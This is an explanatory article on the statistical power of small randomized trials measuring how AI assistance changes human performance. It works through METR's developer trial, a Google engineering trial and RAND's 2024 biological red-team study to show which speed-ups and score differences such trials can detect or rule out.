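# Statistical Power of Small Randomized Trials of AI Assistance

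## What these trials measure and what statistical power means

In the first half of 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, paid 16 experienced open-source programmers to work through 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Reporters and bloggers widely quoted this as evidence that AI slows programmers. For example, *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025), a round-up on a programming blog, quotes one reporter as saying that the tools hindered developers.

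Becker and colleagues cautioned that the slowdown does not imply that AI is useless in other realistic settings, or that later models would fail to speed up the same people. The result is also uncertain because the trial had only sixteen participants. Another sixteen, or the same sixteen with other tasks, would have given a somewhat different figure. Researchers can estimate how different, mostly before a trial starts, and the reasoning is the same whether the participants are programmers, biologists or lawyers.

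Researchers use the term "uplift study" for a trial, usually randomized, that measures how much access to AI changes what people can do. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the name a misnomer in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, a set of interviews led by the research institute RAND, because some of these trials show no improvement. In a randomized trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI assistance. The resulting groups are the arms of the trial, typically "AI allowed" and "AI not allowed". The outcome is what the researchers measure in both arms, such as minutes worked or the share of people who succeed.

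Earlier field studies of programmers used the number of lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) as their outcome. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, because the code becomes wordier or people split the same job into more pieces. METR's researchers had the tasks defined before random assignment and measured how long each one took.

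### Why chance decides who gets AI

Suppose a firm notices that its programmers who use AI finish their work sooner than those who do not. The AI may be the reason, but the keenest programmers may also have taken up AI first, or people may use it for routine jobs and not for hard ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, lists several such rival explanations, including reorganizations that coincide with the tool's arrival. An analyst can adjust only for the factors that somebody measured.

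Random assignment keeps talent, enthusiasm and difficulty from systematically favoring one arm, whether or not anyone recorded them. The arms can still differ by chance. In METR's trial, the tasks assigned to the AI arm happened to look slightly harder. The developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Chance easily produces a gap of that size. Statisticians can calculate how large a chance difference to expect, and that expected size shrinks as the sample grows.

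Random assignment supports a causal claim about the people, tasks and tools in the trial. It doesn't control who volunteers, so extending the claim to other programmers requires further arguments, as does extending it to newer models.

### Luck, significance and power

A commuter wants to know whether a back road gets her to work faster than the main road. Each morning for twenty working days, she flips a coin to choose the road, and she happens to drive each one ten times. Journey times on either road have a standard deviation of 8 minutes. Standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and here it means that roughly two-thirds of journey times are within 8 minutes of that road's average. Her drives on the back road are 5 minutes shorter on average.

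The standard error is how far chance typically puts an estimate like this from the true value. For the average of one group, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations, which is 8/√10, or about 2.5 minutes, for each road. Both averages have this error, so the standard error of the difference between them is larger, about 3.6 minutes. Because of the square root, she would need four times as many mornings to halve this error.

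A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. Here it runs from a loss of roughly 2 minutes to a gain of roughly 12. If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect.

A significance test calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap of 5 minutes or more, in either direction, if the two roads were equally fast. That frequency is the p-value, which is about 0.18 here. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. For a simple comparison like this one, that means the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and hers includes it. People often mistake the p-value for the probability that the roads are equally fast, as the textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* explains.

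She can make two kinds of error. If the roads are equally fast but a run of green lights makes the back road look faster, she changes her route for nothing, which is a false positive. If the back road is faster but a few bad mornings hide it, she stays on the main road and loses those minutes every day for years, which is a false negative. The 0.05 threshold holds the false positive rate at one in twenty however many mornings she drives, but no similar convention limits the false negative rate.

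Statistical power is the probability that a trial gives a significant result when a true effect of a stated size exists. Suppose the back road truly saves 4 minutes, which is half a standard deviation. For an effect of that size, the power table in *How big a sample do I need?* gives 18.5% with ten observations per group, 70% with fifty and 94% with a hundred. With only twenty mornings, she would fail to get a significant result about four times out of five.

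She could raise her power by requiring less evidence before she switches. But if she switches whenever the back road looks even slightly faster, she will switch half the time when the two roads are equally fast. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims. This cuts false positives tenfold but lowers power unless the trial is also larger.

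A trial's power is meaningful only in relation to the effect that matters. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial would find significant with a stated power, usually 80%. J-PAL's *What is the risk of an underpowered randomized evaluation?*, a guide from a research network that runs trials of social programmes, describes a health programme that pays for itself if it cuts hospital stays by 10%, tested in a trial whose minimum detectable effect is a 20% cut. If stays then fall by 15% and the result is not significant, the funder cannot tell whether the true reduction reached 10% or was zero. The funder could have known before spending anything that the minimum detectable effect was twice the effect that mattered.

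### Time on a logarithmic scale

Completion times are hard to average because they can't fall below zero but can run very long. A task that usually takes an hour may take someone four, and a single very slow completion can raise the average a lot. AI's effect on time is also more naturally described as a proportion than as a fixed amount. A tool that halves the work saves five minutes on a ten-minute task and four hours on an eight-hour one. *Analyzing lognormal data* (Motulsky, Head and Clarke, 2025) shows how such multiplicative effects produce skewed data, because doubling a value of 10 adds 10 while halving it subtracts only 5. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes are the same size.

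For this reason researchers often analyse log time, the logarithm of completion time. Subtracting logarithms corresponds to dividing the original numbers, so a difference between the arms in average log time turns back into a ratio:

speed-up ratio = exp(average log time without AI − average log time with AI)

Here exp undoes the natural logarithm. A speed-up ratio of 2x means half the time, 1x means no difference, and anything below 1x is a slowdown. METR's finding that tasks took 19% longer with AI corresponds to a ratio of about 0.84x. The ratio can also compare two AI models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants with Claude Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the result that participants with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up ratio of 1.8x.

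The logarithm has a practical advantage over other ways of transforming skewed data. In *The use of transformation when comparing two means*, Bland and Altman (1996) also tried square roots and reciprocals, but only the logarithm gave a confidence interval that still made sense when converted back to the original units. The logarithm also removes an ambiguity in percentage differences, which depend on the group used as the baseline. In *Percentage differences, symmetry, and natural logarithms*, Cole and Altman (2017) give the example that women are on average 7.7% shorter than men, while men are 8.4% taller than women. Similarly, METR's tasks took 19% more time with AI, or 16% less time without it. The difference in log time is 0.17 in either direction.

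The choice of scale can determine whether a trial reports an effect. Motulsky and colleagues simulated two small sets of drug-potency values from populations that truly differed by a factor of four. Comparing the averages of the raw values gave a p-value of 0.22, a false negative. Comparing the logarithms of the same values gave an estimated ratio of 2.9, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 6.9 and a p-value of 0.015.

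The ratio from log times compares typical times (strictly, geometric means), but an employer may care more about total hours. Becker and colleagues note that the two measures agree only if, roughly, AI shifts log times without changing their spread. Suppose AI makes the typical task 1.5 times faster but also raises the standard deviation of log time from 0.7 to 0.9. If log times follow a bell curve, the speed-up in total hours is then only about 1.3x, because a few tasks that go badly wrong use up much of the time saved.

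A standard deviation of 0.7 in log time means that roughly two-thirds of participants take between half and double the typical time, since exp(0.7) is about 2. With this illustrative figure, a trial of 100 people, fifty in each arm, has a standard error of 0.14 for the difference in log time. If the estimated speed-up is 1.5x, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.14x to 1.97x, so AI helped, but it could have saved anywhere from an eighth of the time to nearly half. If the true speed-up is 1.5x, the trial's power is about 80% at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and about 50% at the stricter threshold of 0.005.

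Real trials of that size look similar. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, had 96 Google engineers do one complex programming task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, a 1.27x speedup. They describe their confidence interval as large.

### How large the trials are

A hundred participants is close to the norm. In interviews with Paskov and colleagues in the summer of 2025, experts discussed 16 separate uplift studies, all but one randomized. The median sample was 110 people, and the range was from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with only three studies above 1,000. Biology was the most common subject, with six studies. These studies are not a random sample of the field, because the team approached 53 experts, partly through referrals, and 16 agreed to talk. But three of the studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security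 reasons, so a survey of published papers would also be incomplete.

Trials with experts are near the bottom of that range, in good part because experts cost more. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) recruited 393 members of the public through an online platform and paid them $4 for a session of about 20 minutes or $8 for one of about 40, which came to about $2,400 in total. METR paid its developers $150 an hour and asked for at least 20 hours, so each developer would cost at least $3,000, more than all 393 participants together.

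Trials of experts are also small because there are few experts to recruit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) studied beginners, so it could recruit through advertisements around Boston at universities, on social media and at community events. Such advertisements will not find fifty people who have each spent years working on the same large code base. Some researchers recruit substitutes, such as law students instead of lawyers, which allows a larger trial but changes the question slightly.

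### Who relies on the results

AI developers use uplift studies to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and governments use them to assess risks and set policy. Seven of the 16 studies in the interviews dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse, such as whether a model would help an attacker. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the outside evaluator METR (2026) tried to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate the company's own AI research. It relied mainly on the model's performance on long, difficult tasks, though a speed-up trial with researchers would address the question more directly. Paskov and colleagues warn that poor studies can lead to false confidence in a system's safety or to needless restrictions on a useful one. The first danger is much greater for a small trial. With 20% power and the usual 5% significance threshold, such a trial would miss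 a real and worrying effect four times out of five, but would raise a false alarm about a harmless model at most one time in twenty.

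## The effects that a dozen or a few dozen participants can detect or rule out

A trial with 20% power for a modest effect may have ample power for a large one, so researchers planning a trial often start by calculating its minimum detectable effect. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, argued for reporting this figure in the outcome's original units, such as dollars earned, because readers can interpret those more easily than a standardized score. When the outcome is log time, the natural way to express the effect is as a speed-up ratio.

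### From the standard error to the minimum detectable effect

In a parallel-group trial, each participant works in only one arm. With n people per arm, each arm's average log time has a standard error of SD/√n. The squares of independent standard errors add, so the difference between the arms has a standard error of SD × √(2/n). With a standard deviation of 0.7 and 12 people per arm, that is 0.29.

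For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the true effect is exactly that large. The estimates scatter evenly around the truth, so half of them fall short, and the power is only 50%. In a bell curve, 80% of the values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. The true effect therefore has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8:

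minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × SD × √(2/n)

With 12 people per arm, this gives a detectable effect of 0.80 in log time, or a 2.2x speed-up (exp(0.80)). AI would have to cut an eight-hour job to about three and a half hours for the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

If the arms differ in size, √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) replaces √(2/n), as in the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs*. Bloom calculates that an uneven split increases the minimum detectable effect by only 2% when 60% of the participants are in one arm, and by only 9% when 70% are.

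The figure of 1.96 applies only if the researchers know the standard deviation. In practice they estimate it from the same participants, and a small sample can easily vary less than the population it comes from, which makes a chance difference between the arms look more significant than it is. The t-distribution allows for this by raising the threshold to 2.07 standard errors with 12 people per arm and 2.23 with six. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for researchers, replaces both 1.96 and 0.84 with t-values, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 2.9 with 12 per arm and 3.1 with six. Few people do this calculation by hand, and *Power analysis*, an online textbook chapter, demonstrates a ready-made function for it in the programming language R.

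The table gives the smallest speed-up that a parallel-group trial has an 80% chance of detecting. The second column gives the same effect in standard deviations, with the t-correction.

| People per arm | Effect in SDs | SD 0.7, normal approximation | SD 0.7, t-corrected | SD 0.5, t-corrected | SD 1.0, t-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.80 | 3.10x | 3.51x | 2.45x | 6.02x |
| 12 | 1.20 | 2.23x | 2.31x | 1.82x | 3.31x |
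| 25 | 0.81 | 1.74x | 1.76x | 1.50x | 2.24x |
| 50 | 0.57 | 1.48x | 1.49x | 1.33x | 1.76x |
| 75 | 0.46 | 1.38x | 1.38x | 1.26x | 1.58x |
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.32x | 1.32x | 1.22x | 1.49x |

The t-correction matters a lot with 6 people per arm, a little with 12, and hardly at all with 25 or more. The last row matches the power table in *How big a sample do I need?*, which gives 80.4% power for an effect of 0.4 standard deviations with 100 people per arm.

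According to the same chapter, most effective educational and therapeutic interventions have effects of no more than 0.3 or 0.4 standard deviations. A trial with 12 people per arm is far too small to detect effects of that size, since it needs one three times as large. But AI can speed up a suitable task far more than a reading programme improves reading, so a trial of 24 people is a reasonable way to look for a tripling of speed, though a poor way to look for a 20% gain. At a standard deviation of 0.7, detecting a 1.2x speed-up takes about 230 people per arm, and detecting a 1.1x speed-up takes about 850.

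An estimate can also be significant even if it is below the minimum detectable effect. *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, from MDRC, an American organization that evaluates social programmes, explains that significance depends only on the first part of the sum, the 1.96 standard errors. With 12 people per arm and the t-correction, any estimated speed-up above 1.81x is significant, but the true speed-up must be 2.31x for a trial to produce a significant estimate four times out of five.

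These figures depend on the choice of test. Bloom recommends a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the intended direction, on the grounds that a programme with no effect and a harmful one call for the same decision. This lowers the multiplier to about 2.5 and the minimum detectable effect with 12 people per arm from 2.3x to 2.1x. A one-sided test is hard to defend for AI assistance, because the slowdown in METR's trial could never have counted as significant in a one-sided test for a speed-up. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter threshold of 0.005 for novel claims, which raises the minimum detectable effect with 12 people per arm to about 3.1x.

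### How realistic a standard deviation of 0.7 is

The minimum detectable effect depends heavily on the spread of completion times. At 12 per arm, it rises from 1.8x in the 0.5 column to 3.3x in the 1.0 column. Researchers have to assume a standard deviation before the trial, and a small pilot won't give them a good estimate. If the measured standard deviation is 0.7 in a pilot with six people per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.5 to 1.2.

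The Google trial provides a better measurement. Paradis and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.69 in log time across their 96 engineers, who all did the same task. That figure combines the two arms, but removing the difference between them lowers it only to about 0.67. Excluding the shortest time would have a larger effect, lowering the standard deviation to about 0.62. The recorded times ran from 4.4 to 271 minutes, and on the log scale 4.4 minutes is more than four standard deviations below the average. Three of the 96 engineers never finished the task, which may explain the very short time. So 0.7 looks about right, or slightly pessimistic, for a well-specified programming task that takes an hour or two.

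Completion times can vary more on longer and less tightly defined tasks. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested how easily developers can extend code that others wrote with AI. Most of 72 participants finished the second task within 300 minutes, but one took an estimated 13 hours. That developer had last worked with Java several versions earlier, spent much of the time catching up, and tried out solutions that never reached the final program. Taking logarithms of the times reduces the effect of such a case, since 13 hours is less than one and a half standard deviations above 300 minutes if the standard deviation is 0.7 on the log scale. But research work often involves this kind of reading and discarded attempts, so a planner would be wise to look at the 1.0 column as well.

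Collecting more measurements from the literature is difficult. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies on AI coding assistants, found that the studies reported completion time in seconds, minutes, hours or percentage changes, and sometimes only as participants' ratings. The reviewers could usually compare the direction of the findings but not their size.

Whether the Google trial was "adequately powered", as Paradis and colleagues describe it, depends on the size of the true effect. With 48 engineers per arm and the spread the trial measured, the minimum detectable effect is a speed-up of about 1.5x. Paradis and colleagues based their expectations on two earlier studies, one reporting a 56% gain in speed and the other a 26% increase in completed pull requests. The trial had good power to detect a gain of the first size, but only about 37% power to detect a true speed-up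 of 1.26x. The result was borderline, as one might expect. The simple comparison of log times was significant (p = 0.038), but after adjustment for the engineers' seniority and coding habits, the interval ran from 0.97x to 1.67x, which includes no effect.

### Which effects a trial can rule out

A significance test checks only whether the data are compatible with zero effect. To judge whether AI could still have doubled people's speed, a reader has to look at the 95% confidence interval. The trial rules out effects outside that interval at the 95% level.

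The interval is symmetric on the log scale, so its ends on the ratio scale are the estimate divided by a factor and the estimate multiplied by the same factor. The next table shows this factor for a standard deviation of 0.7, with the t-correction, and the resulting intervals for two possible estimates.

| People per arm | Divide and multiply by | Interval if the estimate is 1x | Interval if the estimate is 1.3x |
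|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.46 | 0.41x to 2.46x | 0.53x to 3.20x |
| 12 | 1.81 | 0.55x to 1.81x | 0.72x to 2.35x |
| 25 | 1.49 | 0.67x to 1.49x | 0.87x to 1.94x |
| 50 | 1.32 | 0.76x to 1.32x | 0.98x to 1.72x |
| 75 | 1.25 | 0.80x to 1.25x | 1.04x to 1.63x |
| 100 | 1.22 | 0.82x to 1.22x | 1.07x to 1.58x |

In a trial with 12 people per arm, an estimated speed-up of 1.3x has a p-value of about 0.37, far from significant. The confidence interval runs from work taking 39% longer with AI to work taking less than half the time. Any estimate between 1.11x and 1.81x in such a trial is non-significant but compatible with a doubling of speed. If AI truly doubles speed, the trial will give a non-significant result about 36% of the time.

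Large enrolment doesn't protect against this if only some participants supply a completion time. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, had 157 people attempt hacking challenges with or without AI. Among novices who completed a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times faster, and the difference was not significant. In a simple comparison with a standard deviation of 0.7, eight finishers per arm would have been enough to make a ratio of 2.2x significant. Either very few novices finished, or their times varied more widely than that. (Comparing finishers also gives up some of the protection of random assignment, since AI may change who finishes.)

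If AI has no effect, a trial's chance of excluding a 2x speed-up is the same as its chance of detecting a real 2x speed-up, because in both cases the estimate has to land far enough from the wrong value. With 12 people per arm, that chance is 64%. The first table therefore also lists the speed-ups that a trial would exclude four times out of five if AI had no effect. Excluding a large speed-up is harder if AI has a real but smaller effect. With 12 people per arm, the chance of excluding a 3x speed-up is 96% if AI has no effect, but falls to 64% if the true speed-up is 1.5x.

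Small trials are therefore useful for testing claims of very large effects. If a vendor advertises a fivefold speed-up and the tool actually makes almost no difference to speed, six people per arm will usually be enough to refute the claim. Health care evaluators have planned trials on this basis. J-PAL's *Lessons for assessing power and feasibility from studies of health care delivery* describes a trial of a programme that coordinated care for patients with very high medical costs. The minimum detectable effect was 9.6 percentage points in hospital readmissions, and the researchers knew that smaller effects could matter to patients. They went ahead because the trial could test the reductions of 15 to 45% that earlier evaluations of similar programmes had found.

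The same guide contrasts two null results from one study of public health insurance in Oregon. Insurance had no detectable effect on blood pressure, and the interval was narrow enough to exclude the much larger effects that earlier, non-randomized work had suggested. That result gave people who believed the earlier work a reason to revise their view. Insurance had no detectable effect on diabetes either, but that interval included the improvement expected from the number of newly treated patients and the known strength of the drugs, so the result gave no reason to revise that expectation.

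### Showing that an effect is negligible

Researchers who want to show that AI makes no meaningful difference must say in advance how large an effect they would still consider negligible, because no trial can show that an effect is exactly zero. In equivalence testing, they set a margin on each side of zero and run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the effect is above the upper margin and one against the hypothesis that it is below the lower margin. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researchers conclude that the effect lies between the margins. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between them. Drug regulators use this method on log-transformed data to decide whether a generic medicine delivers as much of the active ingredient as the original, with margins of 0.80 and 1.25 for the ratio of the two.

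Those margins would be hard for a trial of AI assistance to meet. At a standard deviation of 0.7, a trial needs about 170 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the speed-up lies between 0.8x and 1.25x, even if AI has no effect. Margins of 1.5x in either direction require about 52 per arm, and margins of 2x require just under 20. With 12 people per arm, the 90% interval extends by a factor of 1.63 on either side of the estimate. Even with an estimate of exactly 1x, the trial couldn't rule out a 1.5x speed-up or slowdown unless participants' times happened to vary less than expected. With six per arm, a trial normally can't establish equivalence even within 2x.

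Safety researchers usually care about an effect in only one direction. If the worry is that a model makes an attacker much faster, a slowdown is no cause for concern, and a one-sided test against the upper margin is enough. The conclusion then depends mostly on the choice of margin, which the researchers have to justify by explaining how much faster an attacker would have to work before the danger changed.

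### When the participants work in teams

The sample size in all these calculations is the number of independent units. If a trial randomly assigns whole teams to AI or no AI, and each team produces one piece of work, then twelve teams of three provide twelve observations, not 36. A team's result may vary less than an individual's, which would make each observation more informative.

When researchers measure each team member separately, the effective sample size lies between the number of teams and the number of people. J-PAL's formula uses the intracluster correlation, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between teams. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × correlation, where m is the team size. With teams of three and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so 36 people provide as much information as 18 independent ones. The effective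 sample size would be 12 if teammates' results were identical and 36 if they were no more alike than strangers' results.

The loss can be large enough to end a project. J-PAL describes a planned trial of online social support for about 25,000 nurses, which could have detected a fall of 1.5 percentage points in staff turnover. The researchers then learned that the hospitals could randomize only whole nursing units, of which there were about 800. That raised the minimum detectable effect to between 7 and 10 percentage points, roughly half of all turnover, and they dropped the study.

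### RAND's 2024 red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a well-known early trial of AI and biological risk, in which twelve teams of three researchers had to play malicious actors and write a plan for an attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, a different one for each, so four teams worked without AI and eight with it. Each member could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks, so the trial could take 2,880 hours of work to produce twelve data points.

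Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. They discussed their disagreements and then submitted final scores. The main outcome was the geometric mean of the two kinds of score, which gives less credit to a plan that is strong in only one respect. Teams without AI averaged 3.52 and teams with AI averaged 3.30, a difference of −0.22 (t = −0.49, p = 0.64).

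Mouton and colleagues published each team's score, from which we can calculate an interval of about −1.25 to +0.80 points. The four scores without AI happen to lie close together, and if we assume that the true spread is the same in both arms, the interval widens slightly, to between −1.4 and +1.0. On either calculation, an average improvement of much more than a point is implausible, but an improvement of half a point remains entirely possible. Plans counted as satisfactory if they scored 7 or more, so the result is good evidence that these models did not lift the typical plan from poor to satisfactory.

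According to the report, its sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest estimate that would be statistically significant, so the power to detect a true effect of that size is only about 50%. Reaching 80% power would require a true effect of about 1.4 points, or 1.7 assuming equal spread.

Scores differed much more between teams than between the arms. Three teams outside the main comparison, with different mixes of experience, worked on one of the scenarios. Two of them used the same language model, and one received the lowest score of all fifteen teams, 1.25, while the other received the highest, 5.24. The experts did not jointly discuss the highest-scoring plan, and such discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues conclude that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it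 had AI.

Walsh (2024), in a commentary for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the study as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack, a stronger claim than this interval supports. The result also applies only to models from the summer of 2023. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that later models do increase the risk.

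Mouton and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would require a sample ten times as large as theirs. Their scores imply that it would take even more teams, about 200 for an estimated difference of 0.22 to reach significance and about 400 for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. They also suggest making the teams more alike by standardizing their skills and giving them the same background information at the start. If this halved the spread of scores, 100 teams would be enough for the same 80% chance.

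## Giving each expert several tasks, and how differences between experts and tasks limit the gain

When each participant does one task in one arm, the comparison is noisy because some people work faster than others and any single task can go unexpectedly well or badly. The standard deviation of 0.7 in log time combines 0.36 from person to person with 0.6 from task to task (the squares add, so 0.36² + 0.6² is about 0.7²). In a within-person trial, each participant does some tasks with AI and others without. A fast worker is fast in both arms, so her speed largely cancels out of the comparison, and using many tasks averages out the variation from task to task.

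### METR's early-2025 trial

The trial with 16 open-source developers used this design. METR advertised for active contributors to large, popular projects, and 51 people filled in an interest survey. It narrowed these to about 20 with a substantial record on their project, and several of those dropped out. It also excluded three developers' work, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating. On average, the remaining 16 had spent five years on their project and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

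Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add that they wanted to work on anyway, splitting large jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take them with AI and without it. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, and they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They did the tasks in any order and reported their own working time, including time spent on revisions after another developer's review. Together, the developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

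The developers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%, as restated in METR (2026). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts, who predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

Becker and colleagues obtained the 19% from a regression on log time:

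log(time) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + luck

Here β is the difference in log time between the arms for tasks with the same forecast, and exp(β) − 1 is the percentage change in time. The raw averages show a slowdown of 34%, but by chance the tasks in the AI arm had longer forecasts, and the regression corrects for that.

The slowdown persisted across many checks. It was 20% without 25 early tasks that METR had randomized by a different method, and 21% among developers who finished all their randomized tasks. About 12% of the tasks never got a review, so the researchers had to fill in the time spent on revisions. Filling in a full hour for one arm and nothing for the other moved the result only to 14% or 23%, depending on which arm got the hour. On a set of tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers'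 own reports. The recordings also showed that developers used no AI on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it on 3 of 54 tasks where it was not. The trial therefore measures the effect of permission to use AI, and the effect of actual use is probably somewhat larger.

### Why sixteen people were enough

The formula for a parallel-group trial, SD × √(2/n), also works with tasks in place of people. If σ is the standard deviation from task to task and each arm has half of the N tasks, it becomes

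standard error = 2 × σ / √N

With σ = 0.6 and 246 tasks, this gives a standard error of 0.077, which is close to the value implied by the published 95% interval. That interval runs from +2% to +39%, or 0.02 to 0.33 in log time. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error in the actual trial was about 0.079.

The number of people does not appear in the formula. With a standard error of 0.077, the minimum detectable effect is a speed-up of 1.24x, or a slowdown by the same factor. If the same 16 people had each done a single task, eight with AI and eight without, the standard error would have been 0.35 and the minimum detectable effect 2.9x. If each developer had done 15 tasks, either all with AI or all without, the minimum detectable effect would still have been about 1.8x. Random variation between tasks would mostly have averaged out, but the eight developers in one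 arm might have been faster than the other eight. A parallel-group trial with one task per person would need about 335 people to be as precise as METR's trial.

Becker and colleagues report no power calculation from before the trial, but one is easy to reconstruct. METR asked each developer for 20 to 40 hours of work, or 10 to 20 two-hour tasks. Sixteen developers would complete 160 to 320 tasks, so the minimum detectable effect would be 1.30x with the fewest tasks and 1.21x with the most. The developers forecast a 24% cut in time, which is a speed-up of 1.32x, and the outside experts expected about 1.6x, so the planned trial was large enough to detect the effects they expected. METR found a smaller effect. If allowing AI truly adds 19% to the time, a repeat of the trial would give a significant result only about 60% of the time.

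The value of 0.6 for σ depends on the forecasts. Individual tasks in this trial were very unpredictable. One participant forecast 30 minutes for a performance problem that took more than four hours, and 20 minutes for a bug fix that took six hours. But the correlation between forecast and actual times was still about 0.6 in both arms. If that also holds for log times, the forecasts explain 36% of the variance, and σ would have been about 0.75 without them. METR would then have needed roughly 385 tasks for the same precision. With only 246, the standard error would have been about 0.10, and an estimated slowdown of 19% would not have been significant. Asking for a forecast adds this power and takes only a minute or two. Adjusting for the forecasts introduces no bias, because the developers made them before the coin flip. Once the regression includes them, knowing which developer did a task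 adds little.

Uneven splits between tasks with and without AI also reduce precision somewhat. One developer had nine tasks with AI and two without, which makes the standard error for that developer's comparison about 30% larger than it would be with an even split. METR started with block randomization, which forces the arms to balance within small groups of tasks, but dropped it because the developers' lists were too short. Across all 246 tasks, the split of 136 to 110 raises the standard error by less than 1%.

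### Tasks that affect one another

The formula assumes that chance variation in task times is independent across tasks. Recht (2025) argues in *Are developers finally out of a job* that this assumption fails in METR's trial because the developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. People get better at a tool after using it eight times, and they slow down at the end of a long session. A task's time can therefore depend on what came before it, which statisticians call interference or spillover. Recht also dislikes calling the study a randomized controlled trial because all 16 developers worked in both conditions.

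If each developer had good weeks and bad weeks that affected tasks with and without AI alike, the estimate would be noisier, and standard errors that allow for related tasks would reflect that. But if most developers saved the AI tasks for the evening, when they were tired, AI would look slower than it is, and a trial with ten thousand tasks would have the same bias. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of such a habit but concede that they cannot rule it out. The slowdown was similar when they left out up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did, so unfamiliarity with the tool is unlikely to explain it.

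Recht would have preferred to see only the average time in each condition, with its standard deviation. That summary would have been easier to defend, but it would have shown the larger slowdown of 34%, part of which comes from the harder tasks in the AI arm.

Recht also objects that the regression gives everyone the same speed-up or slowdown. The standard error depends on this assumption, but the estimate doesn't, because random assignment makes it a fair estimate of the average effect in the trial even if some developers gain and others lose.

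### When AI helps some experts more than others

Suppose the true effect of AI differs from one developer to the next, with a standard deviation of τ in log time. A τ of 0.3 means that if AI makes no difference on average, about two-thirds of developers still have a personal speed-up ratio between 0.74x and 1.35x. A trial with J developers samples J of these personal effects, and their average differs from the average for all developers by chance. This adds a term to the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

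variance = 4σ²/N + τ²/J

For METR's trial with τ = 0.3, the first term is 0.0059 and the second is 0.09/16, or 0.0056. Including the second term raises the standard error from 0.077 to 0.107. More tasks reduce only the first term, so with 16 developers the standard error cannot fall below 0.3/√16 = 0.075, however many tasks each developer completes.

The table shows the smallest speed-up that each design has an 80% chance of detecting when σ = 0.6 and τ = 0.3. One column is for the average effect on the participants, and the other is for the average effect on the population they come from.

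| People | Tasks each | Total tasks | Average for these people | Average for the wider population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 64 | 1.52x | 1.60x |
| 16 | 15 | 240 | 1.24x | 1.35x |
| 16 | 60 | 960 | 1.11x | 1.27x |
| 16 | unlimited | unlimited | approaches 1x | 1.23x |
| 32 | 8 | 256 | 1.23x | 1.29x |
| 60 | 4 | 240 | 1.24x | 1.27x |
| 120 | 2 | 240 | 1.24x | 1.26x |

(The table uses the multiplier of 2.8. Correcting for the small number of people raises 1.35x to about 1.38x.)

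A trial of 60 people with 4 tasks each estimates the effect in the wider population as precisely as a trial of 16 people with 60 tasks each, with a quarter of the total work. The two terms of the variance are equal at 16 tasks per person, close to METR's average of 15. Beyond that point, adding tasks mostly improves the estimate for the people in the trial.

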